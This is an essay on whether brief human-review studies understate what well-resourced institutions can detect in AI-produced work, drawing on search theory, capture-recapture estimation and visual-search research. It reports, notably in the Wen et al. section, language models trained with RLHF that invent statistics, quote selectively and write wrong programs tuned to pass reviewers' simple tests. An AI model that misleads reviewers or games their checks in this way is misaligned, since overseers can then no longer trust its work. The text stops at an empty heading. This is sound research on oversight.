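# Do short review experiments understate what institutions with tools and teams can catch?

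## What do short review studies measure, and what do they leave out?

Review means checking work before anyone relies on it. Programmers read each other's code before it goes into a product, referees read papers before a journal prints them, and engineers check designs before construction starts. Researchers now run the same kind of check on work that AI produces, such as answers, computer programs and data analyses. AI systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for it could not have done themselves. Someone still has to approve or reject that work, and their approval means little if they can't tell whether the work is sound.

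Much of the evidence on what reviewers can catch comes from short review studies, experiments in which one person judges a piece of work in a single sitting, with limits on time, tools or help. The results are often poor. An optimistic objection is that the format is to blame. A government agency deciding whether to trust an AI system's design for a water-treatment plant would have test equipment, several specialists, weeks of working time and some record of its past mistakes. If those resources make a large difference, the experiments understate what an institution can catch.

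To score a reviewer, researchers have to know what is wrong with the work. Often they insert the errors themselves, and these are called planted flaws. In other studies they collect work that already contains errors and compare the reviewer's verdict with an answer key. The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports. A miss is a flaw the reviewer doesn't report, and a false alarm is a reported flaw that isn't there. If a program contains ten planted flaws and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of them real, the detection rate is 60%, with four misses and two false alarms.

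In some studies, reviewers give only a verdict on the whole answer or program. A miss in these studies is an incorrect answer or program that the reviewer approves. AI papers sometimes call this a "false positive", which is confusing because in medicine a false positive is a false alarm.

### A study from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common training method makes the errors of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) harder for people to catch. Their study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is one of the more careful of its kind, but it used small models that are now long out of date.

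The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of outputs. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, because asking people about every output would cost too much, and adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores. People give high ratings to what looks right to them, so training can raise approval without raising correctness.

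Wen and colleagues gave reviewers two tasks. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. A reviewer saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had 3 minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a reviewer saw a contest-style problem and a program that a model had written to solve it, and had 10 minutes to decide whether the program worked. Reviewers in this task could write test cases and run the code.

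The reviewers were better than a random sample. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through a freelancing site, including teachers, writers and editors. They also hired 20 programmers, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well. After each person practiced on ten items, the researchers dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, tested carelessly or submitted verdicts that seemed to come from a chatbot. That left 35 readers and 10 programmers. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. They never judged the same question twice and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

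The reading task had two versions of the reward. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passages. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Programming had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

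| Task and reward | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The miss columns show the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved. Wen and colleagues computed them only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder set of questions can't explain the rise. RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, while misses rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had picked between the two answers at random. If anything, the miss rates slightly understate how often reviewers failed to catch wrong outputs, because "unsure" counted as not approving.

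Nine of the ten programmers did worse on the trained model's programs. The sample is small, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time, so this result is less certain than the reading results.

### What more time could have changed

Much in this study supports the objection that short reviews understate what institutions can catch. The reviewers used nearly all the time they had. Readers took their full 3 minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers averaged 540 of their 600 seconds on the original model's programs and 558 on the trained model's.

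Three minutes is also very little time for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 3,700 English words, which most adults would need around a quarter of an hour to read once. The reviewers must have skimmed or searched for the relevant lines.

For each reading question, three to five people working without a time limit settled the answer key, so the questions were within reach of small groups of ordinary readers with enough time. Wen and colleagues define true correctness as something that untimed experts, often several together, typically establish, and everyday ratings as the work of individuals under a time limit. The people who settled the answer key had an easier job in one respect, because they answered from the passage without reading a language model's argument for the wrong answer.

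Some of the errors look like ones reviewers would catch with more time. In one case, the trained model invented statistics about the economics of open-access journals, and the reviewer wrote that they showed the answer to be correct. Patiently comparing them with the passage would probably have exposed the invention. In other cases, the model quoted real lines from the passage selectively. Wen and colleagues note that even reviewers who tried to verify the evidence against the text had trouble with these cases. A reviewer who looks up a selective quotation will find it in the passage, and must read a good deal of the surrounding text to see the problem.

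### Wrong programs that passed the tests

The programming results fit the objection less well, because those reviewers had a tool and used it. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. The reviewers wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs but still made more mistakes.

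In one problem, a program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue, when tickets cost 25 rubles and customers hold notes of 25, 50 or 100. The original model's program was wrong because of a common mistake, a line that could look up a customer before the start of the queue, and reviewers spotted it easily. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such line. It passed all five tests the reviewer wrote, and the reviewer missed the error.

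The training explains much of this. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This favoured programs that pass the checks people make in a hurry. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read and pushed reviewers towards relying on their tests rather than following the code.

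A well-equipped team might have written tests that exposed the errors in the study's wrong programs, since such tests already existed. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit, and the researchers defined a program as wrong if it failed at least one of them. One program passed four of a reviewer's own tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. However, the study shows that access to a testing tool is not enough, because passed tests gave reviewers a reason to approve wrong programs.

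Institutions tend to spend their extra weeks on work that somebody doubts, so an error that a reviewer confidently accepts is less likely to get a second look. After RLHF, the readers marked more of the wrong answers as correct with full confidence, and the programmers marked more of the wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence. These figures are rough because the payment scheme discouraged answering "unsure".

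Wen and colleagues list the time limit among their study's limitations, calling it "decent yet not redundant", and say that less capable and more capable reviewers would be worth studying. They did not try longer limits. The limit was reasonable for their purpose because they were interested in the ratings that developers use to train and compare models. Those ratings often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute, so 10 minutes with a test runner is generous by comparison. The study did not try to imitate an institution's review before it approves something important, and its setup is a poor approximation of one.

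### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found serious faults in the original study's training code. For the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the language model did not have enough text to work out the answer, and the reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions the language model could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training only for the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the restrictions as part of the design, arguing that real evaluation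 also involves limited information.

The critics are probably right that the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, and that the rise is inflated. But they did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and nothing they found changes the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved in the few minutes they had. Even before RLHF, reviewers approved 30 to 47% of the wrong outputs.

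### The missing resources, and newer studies

The objection concerns four resources: time, colleagues, tools and feedback on past errors. Wen et al. gave reviewers a few minutes and, for the programmers, one tool. Each reviewer judged alone. The researchers also disabled copying in the programming task so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. This was sensible in an experiment on people, but it removed a kind of help that an institution would now very likely use. Colleagues might have mattered too, because two reviewers' verdicts on programs correlated at only 0.63 (1 would mean perfect agreement). A second reviewer would sometimes have objected to a program that the first approved.

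Researchers still use the short format for practical reasons. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how people judge a language model's answers, cut its set to 15 questions to limit the burden on participants and the length of the session. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four short Python files with planted flaws, up to 10 minutes for each file, and no tests. They tracked eye movements to see whether labelling code as AI-written changed how people read it, but did not score whether participants found the flaws. Participants looked at code labelled as AI-written for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements showed no closer reading, so time spent appears to be a loose measure of scrutiny.

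In a much larger study at Microsoft, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which had two or four planted flaws. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) were testing for bias, and they report in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* that participants rated the same code higher when it carried a senior engineer's title. Some participants left no comment even on flawed code, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. They acknowledge that experiments like theirs lack the interaction of real review. In ordinary work, a puzzled engineer can ask the author why a line is there, a resource usually left off lists of what real reviewers have.

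Other recent studies loosen these limits slightly by giving reviewers more time or better tools. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with sufficient time were better at judging sources. Tools and better displays have had more mixed results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. The participants tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but they missed a hidden defect because they never ran the particular check that would have revealed it, and some misread the evidence they had. Their detection of defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

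*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants using a detailed display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

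Knowing the subject does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users who checked AI-written data analyses were more likely to notice faulty logic than omissions. Most did not notice that an analysis of peak sales ignored the seasons, a basic consideration in marketing.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that almost any added resource raises detection. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because giving one participant a better display is very different from having several specialists work for a month.

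### A weak claim and a strong claim

This objection often combines two claims. The weak claim is that institutions catch more than short review studies show. The strong claim is that they catch enough for people to rely on their approval, even of work by AI systems more capable than the reviewers. Evidence for the weak claim does not necessarily support the strong one. Wen's reviewers approved 47.9% of wrong programs. If an institution halved that rate, the weak claim would be true, but the institution would still approve nearly one wrong program in four. Whether that rate is low enough for people to rely on its approval depends on what the programs do.

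Published arguments come close to both claims, though they draw more on the general record of science and institutions than on criticism of the experiments. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on using AI to do AI safety research, comes close to the weak claim. It points out that human evaluation can be given more and better people, more time and more resources. Carlsmith also thinks that people have a fairly strong record of judging research where experiments or mathematical checks can correct them, and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism. But Carlsmith doubts that adding people makes up for a lack of understanding. A giant team of average online gig workers seems poorly equipped to assess new research in string theory, and human string theorists might do no better with string theory from a superhuman AI.

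In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced technology, comes closer to the strong claim. He argues that institutions already manage projects that no single member understands, such as spacecraft that reach the Moon, through delegation, competing proposals, monitoring and review. He thinks the same structure can steer superintelligent AI, with AI systems criticising each other's plans and people choosing among them. But spacecraft are a favourable case, because engineers can fire an engine on a test stand and watch what happens. Carlsmith credits this kind of correction for the good record of science.

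Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even institutions could miss errors in work where later results don't expose them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as measuring whether an advanced AI system is safe. Nobody can responsibly put the system where it could do serious harm and wait to see, so researchers have to measure stand-ins such as honesty. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced safety research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

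Their disagreement with Drexler is largely about whether reviewers' misses are random or systematic. Extra reviewers help a good deal with random misses but much less with systematic ones, which come from the flaw itself and tend to recur whoever looks. If a hundred programmers had reviewed the cinema program and all written much the same five tests, they would all have approved it.

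## What decides whether another hour or another reviewer finds more?

How much a second look adds depends on the mix of random and systematic misses. A reviewer who skipped a faulty line by accident will probably notice it next time, but one who read the line and didn't know it was wrong will gain little from reading it again. Short review studies usually report an average detection rate, which doesn't reveal this mix.

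### Checking as a search

The simplest model treats a reviewer as someone searching for a hidden object. The reviewer looks steadily, with no better idea of where the flaw is, and has the same small chance of hitting on it in every minute. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time that this flaw takes to find, and e is about 2.718. After κ minutes the chance is 63%, after twice as long 86%, and after three times as long 95%. The curve flattens because a reviewer who has probably found the flaw already has little left to gain.

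The formula comes from wartime work on finding submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman set it out in a confidential report, *Search and Screening* (1946), and later published a reworked version of one chapter as *The Theory of Search* (1957). A U.S. Coast Guard guide, also called *The Theory of Search* (1996), builds on Koopman's work and adds that a searcher must recognise an object as the target as well as detect it. A lookout may see a speck on the water and not realise that it is a life raft. Similarly, a reviewer can look at a flaw and take it for sound work. If the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw, its κ is practically infinite, and extra hours spent on it are wasted.

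*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's formula to people who check AI drafts. In this model, a draft contains at most one defect that matters, and the checker weighs minutes spent now against minutes lost later if the defect escapes. Suppose a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with once it has escaped. If 10% of drafts are defective, the best check lasts about 12 minutes and misses a defect in about 0.85% of drafts. If an escaped defect took ten times as long to deal with, the best check would last about 24 minutes and miss a tenth as many. Extra time helps a lot in this model, since every 12 minutes or so of checking removes nine tenths of the defects that remain.

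Reviewers don't always use the time they have. Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the checker examined seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment tested one AI model, not people, but an institution that trusts its source too much could make the same mistake even if it had weeks to check.

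### When some flaws take much longer to find

Lijo's model gives every flaw the same κ, but some real flaws take far longer to find than others. A misspelt variable may take a minute, and a wrong assumption about how two systems interact may take days. Suppose half the flaws in a piece of work have a κ of 10 minutes and the other half have a κ of 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

| Time spent | Quick flaws found | Slow flaws found | All flaws found |
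|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 1 hour | almost 100% | 6% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 100% | 38% | 69% |
| 40 hours | 100% | 91% | 95% |

A ten-minute study of this work would report a detection rate of 32%, while a reviewer with a full working week would find 95% of the flaws. The short study therefore understates what can be caught by a wide margin, as the optimistic objection claims. But returns fall steeply, with the first ten minutes finding about a third of the flaws and the last 32 hours of the week finding about a quarter, at less than one percentage point an hour. An institution gets the full benefit only if it keeps paying for hours in which reviewers mostly find nothing. These figures give no reason to think that the half of the flaws that are slow to find matter less than the half that are quick to find.

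Testing a single time limit doesn't show which situation a study is in. If all flaws had the same κ, a 32% detection rate at ten minutes would imply about 90% after an hour, not 53%. Researchers would have to test several time limits on the same work to tell which applies.

The formula can also be too pessimistic about long reviews. It gives a reviewer the same chance of finding a flaw in the first minute as in the sixtieth, but some flaws only become visible once the reviewer understands the whole text. Wen and colleagues' readers had little chance of finding such flaws because they had no time to read their passages in full. The plain search formula, set to reach 63% detection after an hour, gives 15% after ten minutes and 86% after two hours. A curve that also reaches 63% after an hour, but on which the chance per minute rises steadily from zero, gives 3% and 98%. When Lijo let the chance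 per minute rise or fall, the simple relation between a drafter's error rate and the best checking time no longer held. The search formula is therefore a baseline to compare evidence with, but it is a poor tool for predicting any particular review.

### Adding reviewers

For a group, suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of finding a flaw, and one reviewer's success or failure has no bearing on another's. One reviewer misses the flaw with chance 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

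1 − (1 − p)^n

The share of all the flaws present that at least one member reports is the group's pooled detection rate.

Under these assumptions, people and time are interchangeable. Six reviewers who each spend ten minutes on the work in the table above would together find 53% of its flaws, the same as one reviewer in an hour. In practice, though, one reviewer learns over the hour how the work fits together, while six newcomers each start from nothing. But six people also know different things, so a flaw that would take one of them 1,000 minutes to find might take another only 10.

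People often apply the group formula with a single average for p. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's method for working with AI, uses 0.55 for each of two AI review tools and gets a pooled rate of about 80%, which it calls a 45% improvement over one tool. The 0.55 is doubtful because it comes from an acceptance rate (110 of 200 on the first pass) rather than a count of flaws found. The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the tools are independent, and two AI tools with similar training may well overlook the same things.

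A reviewer who finds 40% of flaws on average can reach that average in very different ways.

| Reviewers | Each flaw has a 40% chance of detection | Chances spread evenly from 0 to 80% | Half the flaws have an 80% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 79% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 50% |

A short review study with one reviewer per item could report a 40% detection rate in two very different cases. If every flaw is equally hard to find, five independent reviewers would find 92% of them. If half the flaws are fairly easy and nobody can find the rest, five reviewers would find 50%, and the third, fourth and fifth would add almost nothing. The average detection rate alone is therefore not enough to predict what a team would catch.

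If reviewers share the same strengths, differences in difficulty between flaws can only make the pooled rate lower than the formula gives for the average detection rate. Early reviewers catch the easy flaws, leaving the harder ones for later reviewers. In the middle column, a single reviewer finds 40% of all flaws, but a sixth reviewer finds only about 14% of those the first five missed.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model makes repeated attempts at a set of problems, and two papers work out the general case. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that after n failed attempts, the weight of problems with success chance p is multiplied by (1 − p)^n, which leaves mostly problems with p close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average failure rate across many problems can fall as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly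 than the exponential fall on any one problem. This happens exactly when the distribution of success chances near zero has a certain shape. In the middle column above, doubling the reviewers from five to ten roughly halves the misses, from 21% to 11%. If very hard flaws were more common than in that column, halving the misses could take four times as many reviewers.

Reviewers with different strengths can find more than the formula predicts. Suppose a plan contains equal numbers of arithmetic and legal errors. One reviewer finds 80% of the arithmetic errors and none of the legal ones, while a colleague does the reverse. Each finds 40% of all the errors, and together they find 80%, compared with the 64% that the formula gives for two independent reviewers. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed that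 the value of using several techniques depends on how good each one is and how their failures are related. Two people who never speak to each other may still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Choosing reviewers or methods that miss different things can therefore be worth more than adding another good reviewer of the same kind.

### Random and systematic misses

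Vision researchers call random misses "stochastic" and systematic ones "deterministic", and they estimate how common each type is by showing people the same picture twice.

Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) used this test in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*. People looked for a letter T among Ls, with 18 or 36 letters in total, and pressed a key to say whether there was a T. They could look for as long as they liked. Half of the 200 displays contained a T, and each display appeared twice, at random points in the experiment.

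P1 is the share of Ts missed on the first showing, and P2 is the share missed on the second. If misses are purely random, they are independent, so the share missed both times should be P1 × P2. If they are purely systematic, people should miss the same Ts again, so the share missed both times should be the smaller of P1 and P2. Real results usually fall between these two predictions, and how far they lie from the random one towards the systematic one gives a rough estimate of the share of misses that are systematic.

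In one condition of their second experiment, for example, people missed 41% of Ts on the first showing and 36% on the second. They would have missed 15% both times if the misses were random, and 36% if they were systematic. They actually missed 20% both times, which is much closer to the random prediction. A second look therefore cut the misses roughly in half, a little less than it would have if the misses were fully independent.

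The first experiment, with 34 observers in the analysis, had similar results. Some Ts stood apart from the other letters and some were in tight clusters. People missed 22% of the separate Ts and 31% of the clustered ones. Wolfe and colleagues estimated that 20% of the misses of separate Ts and 30% of the misses of clustered Ts were systematic, a difference that could be due to chance. Crowding clearly made the search harder, but most misses of clustered Ts were still random, so a high miss rate alone doesn't show that more looking won't help.

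Misses can be less random when targets are hard to see. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman introduced the repeated-display test in experiments published in 2024 and summarised in their follow-up paper, *Errors in Visual Search*. With clear letters on a plain background, almost all misses were random. With letters of varying faintness on a mottled background that imitated a breast X-ray, misses were a mixture of random and systematic, and people missed the faint Ts more systematically. These Ts were still visible to someone who knew where to look.

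In the newest experiment of this kind, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026), 22 people viewed each display twice, looking for up to two Ts. When both Ts were clear, people missed at least one T both times on only 4.8% of displays, about what chance predicts. When one T was clear and the other faint, they did so on 17.8%. The excess came from people missing the same T twice, especially the faint one, rather than from the display being confusing in general. If flaws in a document behave like this, a second reading may catch most of the flaws missed the first time but still miss the same few subtle ones.

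People can find some of these targets by searching differently. In their earlier work, Li and colleagues drew a yellow square around every letter, without marking which one was the T. The squares reduced misses, mainly systematic ones, but slowed people down. Two other aids, a dot that jumped around the screen and a window that moved across it in a spiral, made no difference. In the follow-up, eye tracking showed that the squares led people to look closer to faint letters they would otherwise have passed over. People looked briefly at most of the faint Ts they still missed, but failed to recognise them. So a target that is systematically missed with one search method can be found with another, and changing the method may achieve more than repeating the search.

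Random misses are not perfectly independent. Wolfe and Choi (2025) reanalysed several sets of search data in *Error-prone states in visual search* and found that misses came in clusters, especially when people got no feedback on their mistakes. This is probably because attention drifts for a while. A reviewer who goes straight back over the work may still be inattentive, so a break or a fresh colleague would probably make the second look more useful.

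All of this evidence comes from letter searches, in which the observers knew exactly what they were looking for. A person reviewing a plan may have no idea what type of mistake it contains. Half of the displays in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments contained a T, but flaws in real work may be rare, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. The same person also looked both times, so the results don't show how often two colleagues would miss the same thing. Wolfe and colleagues noticed no display that most observers missed, but they say their study was probably too small to detect anything but the largest effects of that kind. Colleagues might correct each other's personal habits better than one person looking twice would. They might also share a gap in knowledge, and letter searches have no real equivalent of that.

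### Estimating what nobody found

A team reviewing real work doesn't know how many flaws it contains, so the team can't calculate its detection rate. Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research, estimates the total from the overlap between the flaws that different reviewers find. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch another batch. If many of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably covered much of the population.

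The mathematician George Pólya applied the same idea to proofreading in the 1970s, and Klazar (2025) explains the reasoning in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If a text has e errors, and two proofreaders find them with chances p and q, the first finds a ≈ pe errors and the second finds b ≈ qe. If they work independently, they find c ≈ pqe errors in common, so the total e is roughly ab/c. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives (a − c)(b − c)/c as the estimated number of errors both readers missed. If one reader finds 30 errors and the other 24, with 18 in common, the estimated total is 40. They have found 36 between them, so about 4 remain.

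Klazar proved that Pólya's estimate of the total number of errors becomes reliable for independent readers as that number grows, but with few errors it can be almost meaningless. In an example from *Context Engineering*, one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. Because they found none in common, Pólya's formula would require dividing by zero. A standard correction gives a total of 12, as if the second reviewer had found everything, but *Context Engineering* reports that the uncertainty is extremely wide.

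Correlated misses cause a more serious problem, because the estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 flaws and two reviewers each find 40. If every flaw is equally hard to find, about 16 will be on both lists, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100. Suppose instead that each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any of 50 easy flaws and no chance of finding the other 50. They again find 40 each, but about 32 are on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 50. The reviewers have found 48 between them, so they would conclude that about two flaws remain, when there are actually 52.

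The estimate can also be too high. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, while inspectors who specialise find fewer. A small overlap between specialists inflates the estimate, so a well-designed team could appear to have missed far more defects than it did.

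Briand and colleagues tested the method on documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had each searched requirements documents, which describe what a planned system must do, without discussing them. Each document had six to eight inspectors and 15 to 29 defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors' lists to form teams of different sizes and compared the method's estimates with the true totals. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates. They improved the results with a correction based on past experience, which included sorting defects by how many inspectors had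 found them.

Such corrections help with flaws that are hard to find, but they can do little about flaws that no reviewer had any real chance of finding, because the lists contain no evidence of them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of people with a disease from several incomplete records. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that the group missing from every record is always unobservable, and that wrong assumptions about how the records are related bias the estimated total.

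When several reviewers submit nearly the same list of flaws, they may have found almost everything, or they may all have missed the same flaws. To tell which, the institution needs to know about some flaws from another source. It can plant some before the review, though these may be easier to find than natural ones, or it can track flaws discovered after the work is in use.

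## How much does extra time help?

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tested people on the same reading questions with under a minute to answer and with no time limit. Wen and colleagues took their reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

In the timed test, people read the question and the answer options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to choose. They were right 48.2% of the time. In the untimed test, people from the same pool of 45 read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it. They agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time.

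The untimed figure is slightly inflated because these readers' own votes helped determine the answer key. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on hard questions, which most people had got wrong in 45 seconds. Some of the gain came from combining three people's answers, but single readers without a time limit did nearly as well, so most of it probably came from the extra time.

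The untimed readers also needed little time, spending 50 to 60 minutes on each passage, or about 3 minutes per question. Wen's readers had as long for each question, but Pang's could read a passage through once and use what they had learned to answer all 20 questions. A reviewer who stays with one piece of work may therefore get more out of each minute than one who judges many pieces briefly.

Some questions needed no extra time. Pang and colleagues included easy ones, such as who had spoken a certain line, to check that people were trying, and people got 83.8% of these right in 45 seconds. With practice, accuracy on the real questions under the time limit also rose, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because people found better ways to search.

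The best language model of 2021 scored 55.4% on QuALITY, far below people without a time limit. Models have since improved so much that this comparison is outdated, but the comparison between people with and without a time limit still holds.

### Judges with no time limit

No one tried to mislead the people answering questions in Pang's experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took hard questions from the same dataset and added people who argued for wrong answers. The judges saw only arguments and short quotations from the story. In a debate, two people who had read the story defended different answers. In a "consultancy", one person defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.

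Judges could think for as long as they liked and ask for more rounds of argument, though each extra round lowered their score. The penalty was small enough that a judge who gave the right answer an 80% chance would still score higher after another round that raised this to 83%.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The consultancies were longer, averaging 4.0 rounds to the debates' 2.7, but the extra time with one unreliable source did not make up for the lack of an opponent who knew the story. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

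Some judges also stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are rough, since there were only about two dozen mistakes of each type. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round. An institution could easily adopt this rule, and without it, judges may not use the extra time they are given.

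Earlier experiments on the same dataset gave judges 90 seconds with the full passage, and debate didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Besides giving judges more time, Michael and colleagues hid the passage from them, allowed more rounds and let them question the debaters, so the difference in results can't be attributed to time alone.

### Half an hour without the right knowledge

GPQA (2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending an average of over 30 minutes on each question with unrestricted web access. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored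 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect.

The non-experts spent about ten times as long on each question as Pang's untimed readers and did far worse. A QuALITY passage contains nearly everything a careful reader needs, in ordinary English, but a GPQA question requires knowledge that the non-expert has to find, understand and apply, often over several steps. Non-experts struggle to know what to search for or to tell whether a promising page applies to the question. Several months of study might fix this, but that would be learning the subject rather than spending longer on a review.

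GPQA is close to a worst case for extra time, because its writers designed the questions to require knowledge that is hard to find by searching. It doesn't show how often real reviews depend on such knowledge. It also didn't test non-experts under different time limits, so their score doesn't show how much another ten hours would have helped.

Software testers have the same problem. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, describe an earlier study in which they asked testers to think aloud. The testers used their knowledge of the program and its field to decide whether what they saw was a defect, and they would have missed many defects without it. Someone who doesn't know how a payroll system should treat unpaid leave may not recognize a mistake in it, even after watching the system repeat it for a week.

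GPQA's history as a test of AI is a separate matter. GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest 198 questions when the set came out. Later models have done substantially better, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still treats these questions as a useful way to compare leading models.

### Longer than half an hour

Half an hour is short by an institution's standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied much longer budgets in RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research engineering tasks. Human experts' scores kept rising as the total time budget grew from 2 to 32 hours. But each attempt lasted 8 hours, and the 32-hour figure is the best score from several attempts, so it shows how much retrying helps, not what one expert would achieve by working for 32 hours.

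RE-Bench also measures building rather than reviewing. Someone who is improving a program can run it, see whether a change helped and keep the better version. A reviewer who reads for another day may get no sign of whether there is anything left to find. The result applies best to reviews that involve building something, such as an independent version of a calculation, where further attempts would plausibly keep helping.

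Extra time helped less in longer inspections. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite data from Biffl and Halling in which a single inspector found 18% of the defects in four hours and 21% in six. The two extra hours increased the inspection time by half but the number of defects found by only a sixth. If all the defects had been equally hard to find, the search formula would have predicted about 26% after six hours, so the easier ones were probably running out.

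Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test software by hand, either in a fixed two-hour slot or for as long as they needed, which averaged 9.9 hours. Five of the two-hour testers, working 10 hours in total, together found 71% more defects than one tester without a time limit. Late in a long session, another hour from the same person apparently turned up far fewer defects than an hour from someone new.

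Time limits don't always reduce detection by much. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, covers experiments on manual testing and on reading requirements documents to find defects. Time pressure clearly reduced the number of defects people found in testing, but the drop in reading was small enough to be due to chance. In both cases, people found more defects per hour under pressure.

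### How fast reviewers read

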